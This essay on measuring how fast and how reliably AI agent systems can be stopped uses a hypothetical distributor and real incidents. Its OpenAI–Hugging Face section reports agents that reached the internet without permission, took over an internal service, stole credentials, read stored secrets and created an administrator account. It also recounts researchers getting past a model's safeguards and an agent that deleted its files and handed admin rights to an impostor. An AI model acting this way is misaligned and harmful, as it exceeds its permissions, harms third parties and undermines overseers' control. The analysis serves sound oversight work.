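In June 2026, Anthropic had to carry out an order and had no narrow way to do it. It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon reported this to the US government on the evening of June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon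 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early the next day, a Friday, trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), that the Commerce Department had sent it. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

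The order applied to foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic was already keeping out foreign adversaries, according to Axios, but nationality is harder to check than location because a German living in Ohio looks much like any other customer there. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone, including the American customers the order did not cover.

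Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the next day, called the 15-day absence of Fable 5 "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and other early users. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on July 1. Customers who rented it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer. A company in the distributor's position would have been without its model for more than two weeks.

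During those weeks, Anthropic built a much narrower stop by training a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognize the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, but this drawback is small compared with withdrawing a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

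Whether the danger justified any stop is still disputed. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is right, a narrow stop on the first day might have prevented the broad one. A nationality check alone might not have been enough, because officials reportedly demanded at 1 p.m. that Anthropic take both models down, and they might not have accepted less.

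Still, because Anthropic had no check on users' nationality, an order about foreigners led it to withdraw access from everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need such controls. But a provider might then have to collect identity documents from all its users to prepare for an order that may never come.

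No company can prepare for every kind of partial stop, so the distributor should identify the likely ones. It would have to stop handling one product after a food recall, stop selling to one country after a new sanction, and cut off one outside service after a break-in at a supplier. If every action an agent takes is labelled with its product, country and service, the company can block only the affected actions, rather than having to stop all dispatch to hold back one batch of cheese.

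### When standing still is dangerous

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that specifies the order of steps in a stop. Yet he argues that whether an agentic system ends up in a safe state depends on which stop points someone used and what they preserved at each step. A system that is doing nothing may not be harmless.

On the night of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running to keep up the pressure in the locomotives' air brakes. That locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its engine, put out the fire and left. Nobody started another locomotive, and the air slowly leaked out of the brakes. About an hour later the train began to roll, and it ran about seven miles downhill into the town, where it derailed and burned. Forty-seven people died.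 Canada's Transportation Safety Board later estimated that holding the train without the air brakes would have required at least 17 hand brakes.

Shutting off the engine was a sensible response to an engine fire, but it led to disaster because the parked train was safe only while the engine was running. A spring-loaded shutdown valve works the opposite way and closes when it loses power.

The distributor could make the same mistake in software. Suppose the dispatch agents put a hold on any order whose payment looks doubtful, and at 5 a.m. the haulier collects every order without a hold. If an engineer pauses the agents at midnight, nobody adds the holds, and the doubtful orders leave with the rest. The distributor can prevent this by requiring the agents to release each order before it leaves, so that pausing them keeps the goods in the warehouse.

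A driverless taxi can stop by itself, but a stopped car can block traffic. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and occasionally to ask for confirmation before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road and added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them.

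Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable default for one car at one broken light, but it fails when a single event puts hundreds of cars into the same state and they all need the same staff to get out of it. The outage had also knocked out cellular networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stalled cars could become obstacles in an earthquake, flood or fire. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator's system treats each car as independent.

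Waymo then paused the service in a better way, by directing the cars to pull over and park and bringing them back to their depots in waves. Cars stopped at the kerb or in a depot are out of the way, unlike cars stopped in a traffic lane. Waymo also began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in Wuhan, China, many in the middle of roads, in what police called a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Passengers were stuck for hours. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stopped cars. China then suspended new licences for autonomous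 vehicles (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*).

Waymo cars in San Francisco later ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July in 2026, as reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). In November, several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Waymo paused its service again, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). These news reports cover conspicuous failures and don't give a failure rate. They do suggest that an operator needs a safe state for each situation its cars may be in, and that a flat battery can leave a car unable to reach that state.

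The distributor's vans have human drivers, who can finish their rounds while the agents are down. Its chilled food is more like the parked train. If dispatch stops with pallets on the loading bay, they might be safe for an hour before someone has to move them to the cold store. The entry for dispatch should therefore include that time limit and the name of the person who will move the pallets.

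## Measuring how long a stop takes

The distributor's list gives a time to harm for each activity, which is useful only when compared with a measured stop latency. The company has only a poor record of that latency from the night of the wrong prices. Of the 90 minutes, 55 passed between the alert and the last pauses, but nobody wrote down when the engineer finished one task and began the next. The company therefore can't tell whether she spent most of that time making sense of the alert, which would call for better alerts, or looking for a colleague with access to the third account, which would call for giving her that access.

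### Six stages

Stop latency divides into six stages, each with its own causes of delay. In the table, an endpoint is anything the stop command must reach, such as a server, an agent's program or an app on a customer's phone.

| Stage | Begins with | Ends when | Best record of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First detectable sign of trouble | An alert reaches someone, or some program, able to act | Alerting system's log |
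| Verification | The alert | Someone establishes that the trouble is real | Note in the incident log |
| Decision | That finding | Someone with authority orders the stop | Note in the incident log |
| Transmission | The order | The last endpoint receives the command | Acknowledgement from each endpoint |
| Execution | Receipt of the command | The last agent issues its last instruction | Logs of the services that the agents call |
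| Tail | The last instruction | Someone confirms that earlier instructions no longer cause harm | Records of the supplier, haulier or web shop |

In real stops, the stages can overlap. The engineer, for example, held dispatch while she was still verifying. Some stops are ordered from outside. In June, officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models. A company that receives such an order has little to do in the first three stages, and transmission, execution and the tail take up most of the time.

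The starting time is the hardest to record, because nobody knows at that moment that anything is wrong. Staff have to find it in the logs afterwards, and the time they choose depends on what they count as the first sign of trouble. On October 20, 2026, the electricity supply failed at a data centre in Google's London region, and batteries kept the servers running for another seven minutes. Google Cloud (2026) puts the start of the incident at 7:00 a.m., when the servers went down. Its engineers received an automatic alert at 7:04, four minutes after the servers went down and eleven minutes after the supply failed.

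The times of verification and decision are easy to lose because both happen in people's heads. The person running the incident has to write down "confirmed real" and "stop ordered" as each happens, with the hour and minute. Software can record the other stages, as long as all the clocks agree. If the clocks in two cloud accounts differ by a minute, a two-minute transmission can appear to take one minute or three.

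For execution and the tail, the times should come from the receiving end, not from the agent's report. The supplier's order book shows when the last bad order arrived, and a harmless test order confirms that the account is closed if the supplier rejects it.

### Verifying first or pausing first

Suppose the 240 ordering agents start buying goods that nobody wants from suppliers who don't accept cancellations. The two hours that the company's list allows for ordering would then not apply. The agents place 20 bad orders a minute at $500 each, which costs the company $10,000 a minute.

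The alert fires after 6 minutes. An engineer spends 30 minutes checking that the orders are wrong and not, say, preparation for a sale. A manager takes 5 minutes to approve the stop. The command needs 2 minutes to reach all three cloud accounts, and the agents then halt within seconds, counted here as zero. By then a queue holds 200 finished orders, and the purchasing software goes on sending them for another 10 minutes.

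| Stage | Verify, then pause | Pause on the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Verification | 30 minutes | during the pause |
| Decision | 5 minutes | none needed |
| Transmission | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Execution | seconds | seconds |
| Tail | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 53 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Cost of bad orders | $530,000 | $180,000 |

A faster stop command would barely help in the first column, because transmission accounts for only 2 of the 53 minutes, while people account for 35. In the second column, the software pauses the agents as soon as the alert fires, which saves $350,000 because the agents buy nothing while the engineer does the same half-hour of checking.

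Pausing first causes more false stops, since every mistaken alert now halts purchasing. If a needless pause costs $5,000 in late orders and staff time, pausing first is cheaper as long as the company has fewer than 70 false stops for each real fault. For an activity where a needless pause costs $50,000, the limit falls to seven. This calculation leaves out the effect on staff, who may stop taking alerts seriously well before they have seen 70 false stops. It also assumes that a pause is safe, which is true for buying stock but not for a loading bay full of chilled food.

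To judge either total, the distributor has to compare it with the time to harm. If it could absorb a loss of at most $300,000, it would have 30 minutes. The 53-minute stop would finish 23 minutes too late, and the 18-minute stop would finish with 12 minutes to spare. If a software update then doubled the agents' speed, they would place 40 bad orders a minute and the distributor would reach its limit in 15 minutes. The 18-minute stop would then be too slow, even though nobody had changed the stop procedure.

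The breakdown shows that the tail now accounts for more than half of the 18 minutes, so the cheapest improvement is to freeze the queue along with the agents. That would cut the total to about 8 minutes. An engineer who had only the total might have spent the money on faster alerts, which could save at most 6 minutes.

### Reporting the slow cases

Suppose the company has timed 20 stops and drills. Eighteen of them took between 12 and 25 minutes and averaged 18. The other two, both late on a Sunday, took 70 and 95 minutes. The median is still about 18 minutes, well under the limit of 30, but a stop that takes longer than the limit has failed. Two failures in 20 would mean a risk reduction of ten, the very bottom of the lowest safety level used in process plants. At $10,000 a minute, those two stops would also account for a third of all the losses.

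A report on stop latency should give the median, the slowest cases and the share of stops that took longer than the time to harm. Adding up the median time for each stage is not a substitute, because the stages tend to be slow together. On a Sunday night, for example, the alert goes unread for longer, the engineer has fewer people to ask, and the manager is asleep.

The same problem appears within a single stop, because the command reaches some endpoints later than others. If 237 of the 240 ordering agents pause within twenty seconds, but the other three check for new commands only every fifteen minutes, the median is at most twenty seconds even though the full stop can take fifteen minutes. The delay hardly matters here, since the three agents would place about four more orders, worth $2,000. It would matter a great deal if one of them could sign bulk contracts or restart the other agents.

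An incident at Google shows how widely the time of recovery can vary. On February 27, 2026, a faulty configuration change to the safety filter behind the Gemini models made customers' requests fail. According to Google Cloud, an automatic alert reached its engineers after 17 minutes, and they reversed the change. Most errors ended after 83 minutes for customers with reserved capacity and after 103 minutes for those who paid per use. Full recovery took 118 minutes.

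The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) requires the company's teams to document how much time may pass "until the feature can be turned off across all endpoints", and how long it may take to return the whole system to an earlier version and to update each model. For failures that a team can foresee but not prevent, the standard also calls for a fallback and an estimate of the time needed to bring it into use.

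"All endpoints" is the right test because it rules out an answer based on the typical server. But the requirement sets no maximum, so a team could write down three days and comply. It also allows an estimate and leaves out the minutes or hours before anyone decides to switch the feature off. Credentials that expire unless renewed would limit how long transmission could take.

### Knight Capital and Google Cloud

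Stop times are so far better documented for ordinary automation than for AI, and the best-known example comes from the stock market. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. For about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, its order router bought and sold shares that nobody had asked for. The firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute, which is a thousand times the distributor's rate.

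The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the morning of the failure. A technician did not copy new software to one of the router's eight servers. The old code on that server no longer tracked how much of a customer's order it had filled, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges without stopping. In all, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the router and the error. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The stop took about two and a quarter hours if counted from the first e-mail, or 45 minutes if counted from the first bad trade.

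Nearly all of those 45 minutes went to verification. Senior staff noticed a large volume of unexplained positions at the opening but could not quickly trace them, and the technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse by starting the old code there too. If the team had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would have caused no trading losses.

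Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and the SEC found that its technicians needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The firm ended with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, bought and sold short, which grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic $2 million limit would have tripped almost immediately, long before anyone could have understood the fault.

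Google's engineers had a stop ready when much of Google Cloud failed on June 12, 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), posted by an affected customer, reproduces Google's report in full. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the system that checks whether each request is allowed. The change spread worldwide within seconds, and the checking programs crashed everywhere.

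| Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were working on the incident |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| About 25 minutes | The "red button", a switch built to turn off the faulty feature, was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The switch had reached every region |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice |
| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | The last region had recovered |

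Detection and verification were very fast here. But after finding the cause, the engineers needed about 15 minutes to prepare a switch that already existed and another 15 to roll it out, while the bad data had spread just as far in seconds. Both delays would be reasonable in ordinary maintenance, where a slow rollout lets engineers catch mistakes. An emergency switch needs to roll out faster, at least as fast as faults spread.

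The last stage took the longest. The harm in this incident was the outage itself, so the time is measured until the service came back. In the largest regions, the restarting programs all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases. According to Google's report, the overload happened because the programs did not wait a random and increasing time before each retry.

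Customers learned about the outage late because Google's incident status page had gone down too. Some also lost their own monitoring in the same minute because it ran on Google Cloud. The distributor would have the same problem if its agent alerts ran only in the three cloud accounts that host the agents.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of hacking ability, and the incident provides the most detailed timing yet for stopping AI agents. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and, for July 16, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

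| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
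| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it detected and responded to an intrusion by AI agents earlier that week |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises a new alert |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI has blocked all new launches of the test, and finds that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion |
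| July 23 | Staff report the whole family of experimental models shut down |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Responders find and shut down one more version from the same family |

How long the stop took depends on which row the count starts from. The first runs were stopped five hours and 34 minutes after the July 19 alert, 22 days after the June alert, and almost eight weeks after the first sighting in May. Counting from the first detectable sign favours the longer figures, and OpenAI concedes that with hindsight "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. But the signs in May came from other runs, before the July attack began, so eight weeks is a doubtful measure of how long that one stop took.

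OpenAI's stop came too late to make any difference to Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the records of the agents involved, about 700 of which had joined the attack. Activity peaked on July 11 and fell after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, a week before OpenAI's alert. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended then, but no one at OpenAI had decided to stop the attack.

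Attribution was slow, and none of the six stages includes the time it took. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and could defend its own machines, but it could not switch off agents running on someone else's. OpenAI could switch them off but did not know that they were its own. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which the programmer Simon Willison based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled because somebody had used them in the attack. When one organisation is harmed and only another can stop the agents, the total should include the time they need to find each other.

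OpenAI's timeline for July 19 doesn't record when responders confirmed the problem or when they decided to act, so an outsider can't divide the five and a half hours between verification and decision. It does show the harm the agents did during that time. At 14:43 they stole credentials that they used to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. At 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the runs, so it was part of the tail.

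The version found on July 29 is the clearest example of the slow endpoint. It carried little traffic, and staff had reported the whole family shut down six days earlier. A stop report based on what the responders knew on July 23 would have wrongly given a latency of four days.

OpenAI has since set time limits for the early stages. Its monitoring software now checks models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same procedure.

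OpenAI's rule requires a pause when the responders are unsure. At Knight, the router kept running while they were unsure. For the alert at 12:03 on July 19, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. It might not have helped on June 27, because the staff that day understood what the alert was about, and people who expect hacking in a hacking test could still call it a false alarm within the half-hour.

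OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying this incident, and the next one may look different. The monitoring also relies partly on the models' written reasoning, which other research cited by Fortune has found to be an unreliable guide to a model's actual goals.

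The thirty-minute deadline also suits a particular kind of harm. If the distributor copied the rule, its engineer would use the full half-hour, the stop would no longer include the manager's five minutes, and it would take 48 minutes and cost $480,000. Purchasing would need a deadline of a few minutes, or zero, as in the automatic pause. The rule also depends on somebody answering the page. OpenAI is building software that would automatically end a test if the people it pages do not respond within a short time.

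## Measuring how complicated a stop is

Two stops that each take 18 minutes can differ greatly in how likely they are to go wrong. An engineer might give a single command and wait for a queue to empty, or she might have to work through forty screens, where missing one leaves some agents running. To tell such stops apart, a company has to measure stop complexity as well as stop latency.

### Five counts

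A short profile of five counts describes the complexity of a stop. The last column applies it to the distributor's night of wrong prices.

| Count | What it includes | Wrong prices |
|---|---|---|
| Required actions | Everything a person has to do separately to reach the safe state | 5 |
| People or firms | Everyone who has to act | 2 |
| Permissions | Separate logins or approvals | 3 |
| Judgments | Choices under pressure that no written instruction settles | 2 |
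| Ordering rules | Requirements that one action come before another | 1 |

The two judgments were whether the low prices were a fault and what to halt first. Running a script that revokes 36 credentials counts as one action because the engineer has only one step to remember, though somebody has to test all 36 commands beforehand.

People and permissions need to be counted separately because the person who can act is often not the obvious one. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a stop its "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Perez adds that even at a single stop point, different parties may hold the permissions needed for a lasting halt. In that case, nobody can carry out the stop alone, even though it is technically possible.

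Adding the five counts into one score can make an impossible stop look simple. The engineer's stop would score 13. Perez imagines a case in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child without an account. Switching off the oven takes one action, one person and one permission, for a score of 3, yet the stop is impossible because the child doesn't have the permission.

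A single judgment can also prevent an otherwise easy stop. The rules require pilots to break off a landing and go around if they approach the runway too fast or badly lined up. Pilots have the means to do this, but according to research that Perez cites, they do it in only about 3% of such approaches.

The remedies also differ, since a script can replace thirty actions but can't fix a missing permission or a pilot's hesitation. A lower count isn't always better, because a stop can require too few permissions. Perez recounts such a case, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

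### How small errors add up

Suppose a stop has n required steps, each step fails independently with probability p, and any failed step makes the whole stop fail. The stop then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a stop with three steps succeeds 97% of the time, while one with forty steps succeeds only 67% of the time.

The formula is strict, since missing one of 36 credentials might leave only a single service exposed, which is better than leaving 400 agents running. But one omission can be enough to cause a disaster, as it was at Knight Capital, where the technician skipped only one of eight servers.

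Adding a second path to the same safe state improves the odds of a successful stop far more than removing a step or two. If each path has three steps and fails 3% of the time, and the failures are fully independent, both paths fail about 0.09% of the time.

### Realistic error rates

The 1% figure comes from the nuclear industry, where analysts have long had to estimate how often operators make mistakes. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, set out in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst using it breaks a task into steps, looks up an error probability for each step and combines the probabilities in a tree.

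The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a worked example in which operators carry out a long emergency procedure without ticking off the steps. In it, the chance of skipping any given step is 1%. The chance of picking the wrong switch from a group of similar ones is 0.3% if only the labels distinguish them, and 0.1% if the designers have grouped the switches by function. The chance of misreading a number is 0.6% on a chart recorder and 0.1% on a digital display.

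A cloud console that lists 36 credentials differing only in name is much like that group of similar switches. If the engineer might either skip a credential or pick the wrong one, p rises to 1.3%, and the forty-step stop succeeds 59% of the time. This increase in p is smaller than the uncertainty in the rates. The NRC treats each rate as the middle of a range that runs from a third of that rate to three times it. With a base rate of 1%, a forty-step stop could succeed anywhere from 30% to 87% of the time.

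Those figures don't include stress. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, starts with a basic error rate for the type of task and multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) reviewed the multipliers against later research. These are the maximum multipliers for some conditions that an engineer might face at night.

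| Condition | Error rate multiplied by up to |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | 17 |
| Time pressure | 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 |
| Time of day (worst around 3 a.m., best around 4 p.m.) | 2.4 |
| High emotional stress | 2 |

An analyst rarely applies the full multiplier. If the maximum is M and the analyst judges that a share s of the condition is present, the error rate is multiplied by (M − 1) × s + 1. HEART's basic error rate for changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking, is 0.3%. Suppose the distributor's engineer is under half the maximum time pressure, which gives a factor of 6, and it is nearly 3 a.m., which gives a factor of 2.4. Her error rate is then 0.3% × 6 × 2.4, or 4.3% per step. At that rate, she would complete a three-step procedure successfully 88% of the time and a forty-step procedure 17% of the time.

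If she had also never carried out the stop before, the full factor of 17 would raise her error rate to 73% a step. That is hard to believe, so multiplying these factors together is better for comparing two designs than for predicting how often either will fail. The evidence for the multipliers is also limited. Bell and Williams assessed some 25,000 papers and found only 180 with usable error data. They raised the multiplier for emotional stress from 1.3 to 2 based on a few studies, and suspect that it should be higher. But unfamiliarity and time pressure have much larger multipliers than the other conditions, so a company probably still gains more by rehearsing the stop and giving its staff more time than by choosing people who stay calm.

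Judgments fail more often than actions. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, gives 16% as HEART's average failure rate for a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill, before adjusting for pressure. A judgment with that failure rate reduces the chance of success as much as seventeen steps that each fail 1% of the time.

Kelly and Boring's (2009) training course for the NRC, *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, covers another method, SPAR-H, which has lower basic error rates of 1% for a diagnosis and 0.1% for an action. High stress doubles both rates and having barely enough time multiplies them by ten, so together they raise the rates to 20% and 2%. Under both methods, a hurried judgment is one of the parts of a stop most likely to fail.

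### Why a second attempt often fails too

All these calculations assume that errors are independent. For a single chain of steps, this assumption matters little. One failed step makes the whole stop fail, so further mistakes in the same attempt don't change the outcome. If mistakes cluster in a few attempts, more of the other attempts have none, so the chain succeeds slightly more often than the formula predicts for the same average error rate.

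It is too optimistic to assume that a backup fails independently of the first attempt, because the same cause can make both fail, just as it can with two valves. An engineer who revoked the wrong credentials because her list was out of date will probably use the same list again.

THERP allows for this by raising the probability that the second attempt fails once the first has failed. Let k be the probability that the second attempt would fail by itself. After a first failure, it becomes a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence. The value of a is 5% for low dependence, one-seventh for moderate, one-half for high and 100% for complete. Kelly and Boring include a worksheet for choosing the level of dependence according to who makes the second attempt, how soon and where. The table applies the formula to the two three-step paths.

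| Who tries the second path | Dependence | Both paths fail |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, minutes later, in the same place | Complete | 1 time in 34 |
| The same person, minutes later, elsewhere | High | 1 in 65 |
| Someone else, minutes later | Moderate | 1 in 200 |
| Someone else, much later | Low | 1 in 430 |
| Fully independent attempt | None | 1 in 1,100 |

If the engineer tries both paths from the same desk, the second path doesn't improve the estimate. Having a different person try the second path improves it about sixfold, still far less than full independence would. Extra checkers also have limited benefit, because by the fourth error in a row the worksheet requires at least high dependence, so the person who might have caught the mistake misses it at least half the time. For a rough first estimate, Kelly and Boring advise never setting the joint probability of several errors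 in a sequence below 5%. The 0.09% for two independent paths is more than fifty times lower than that floor.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the values of a never had a documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades although the handbook recommended revising them. They estimated dependence of 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions, using records of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which a student failed both actions, and pairs with no joint failure are left out, which pushes the figures up. Even so, all eight exceed THERP's value for moderate dependence, so the odds in the table may be too favourable.

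Under newer NRC guidance, analysts work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action. A designer can do this without numbers by asking whether the backup would still work if the engineer had misunderstood the fault, lost her login or used the wrong list.

### Finding a safe order

A stop with several ordering rules is easier to check when drawn as a dependency graph, with a box for each action and an arrow from each action to those that must wait for it. The same information fits in a table. Suppose the distributor has to stop all 400 agents after a pricing fault. Each cloud account holds its own credentials for the 12 outside services. The alert reaches the engineer and her colleague at the same time, but the colleague, the only one who can open the third account, needs 20 minutes to get to a computer.

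| Box in the graph | Minutes | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague reaches a computer | 20 | Nothing |
| Revoke 12 credentials in account 1, haulier first | 12 | Nothing |
| The same in account 2 | 12 | Nothing |
| The same in account 3 | 12 | Colleague |
| Shut down the programs in each account | 2 per account | Revocations in that account |
| Restore and check the approved prices | 15 | Shutdowns in all three accounts |

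The prices have to come last because any pricing agent still running could overwrite them. You can find a safe order by crossing off any box that is waiting for nothing and repeating until none are left. When several boxes are free at once, different people can work on them in parallel.

The stop takes at least as long as the slowest chain of arrows. Here that chain runs through the third account and takes 20 + 12 + 2 + 15 = 49 minutes. The chains through the other two accounts take 29 minutes each, so assigning more people to those accounts would not make the stop faster.

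If the company gave the engineer access to the third account, every chain would take 29 minutes. But if she worked alone, she would need 14 minutes for each account and 15 for the prices, or 57 minutes in all, which is longer than before. The longest chain gives the minimum time for a stop, assuming there are enough people. To stop in 29 minutes, the distributor would need three people, each with access to a different account.

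Sometimes no more boxes can be crossed off because each remaining box depends on another. Suppose the dispatch agents must keep running until staff have moved the chilled pallets into the cold store. The last free space there is reserved for a delivery due at dawn, so the ordering agents must first cancel the delivery. They need a final stock count to cancel it, and the dispatch agents produce that count only after they have stopped.

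This is a cycle, so no order of these actions is safe. An engineer who discovers it during a stop at night has to break one of the rules without time to find out which matters least. If the designer finds the cycle beforehand, they can remove a dependency, for example by letting the ordering agents use the latest hourly count, or add a buffer. If a refrigerated trailer can hold the pallets for eight hours, dispatch can stop first, and staff can deal with the cold store in the morning.

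### The same stop through a shared gate

Working account by account, the two colleagues need forty actions to revoke 36 credentials, shut down programs in three accounts and restore the prices. Suppose instead that every request from an agent to the web shop or an outside service passes through a shared gate, a single program that can also shut down the agents' programs. The engineer then closes the gate, sends one shutdown command and restores the prices.

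| | Account by account | Shared gate |
|---|---|---|
| Required actions | 40 | 3 |
| People | 2 | 1 |
| Permissions | 3 | 2 |
| Judgments | 2 | 1 |
| Ordering rules | 3 | 2 |
| Longest chain | 49 minutes | 18 minutes |
| All actions succeed, at 1% errors a step | 67% | 97% |
| All actions succeed, at 4.3% errors a step | 17% | 88% |

With the gate, the engineer only has to judge whether the fault is real. Without it, she also has to choose which account to start with, while agents in the others keep working. The second permission she needs for the gate stop is for the account that hosts the web shop, where she restores the prices.

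With a 1% chance of error in each of the three actions, a stop succeeds 97% of the time. If the engineer also misjudges the fault 16% of the time, that falls to about 82%. Most failures then come from misjudgment, so reducing three actions to two would gain only about one percentage point, whereas a clearer alert or an automatic trigger could gain much more.

The percentages don't include failures of the gate itself. If it jammed open, the short stop would fail completely, so the company should keep the forty-step procedure as a backup. The colleague should start it, since a second attempt by the same engineer at the same desk would add little or nothing to the estimated chance of success.

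### Does counting steps reward crude stops?

A designer could lower the count by switching off more of the system. Taking the whole web shop offline would end the underpriced sales with one action, one permission and no ordering rule, which looks simpler than closing the gate.

Part of that advantage disappears when the count includes every action needed to reach the safe state. Goods already sold at the wrong price are still waiting for a van, so somebody also has to hold them. If the engineer and her colleague cancelled the key to the rented model instead, they would still have to shut down the programs in three accounts and restore the prices, for a total of five actions.

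Some crude stops are simple even when counted honestly, so the company should report the cost of each stop beside its profile. Suppose the company earns $40 on a normal order and its shop takes 200 orders an hour in the afternoon and 20 at night. Taking the shop offline then costs $8,000 an hour in the afternoon and $800 at night. Suppose stopping all the agents through the gate costs $1,000 an hour in staff time and late deliveries, while the shop keeps selling at approved prices. The gate is much cheaper in the afternoon, but at night taking the shop offline is slightly cheaper and also simpler, so the company has no reason to avoid it.

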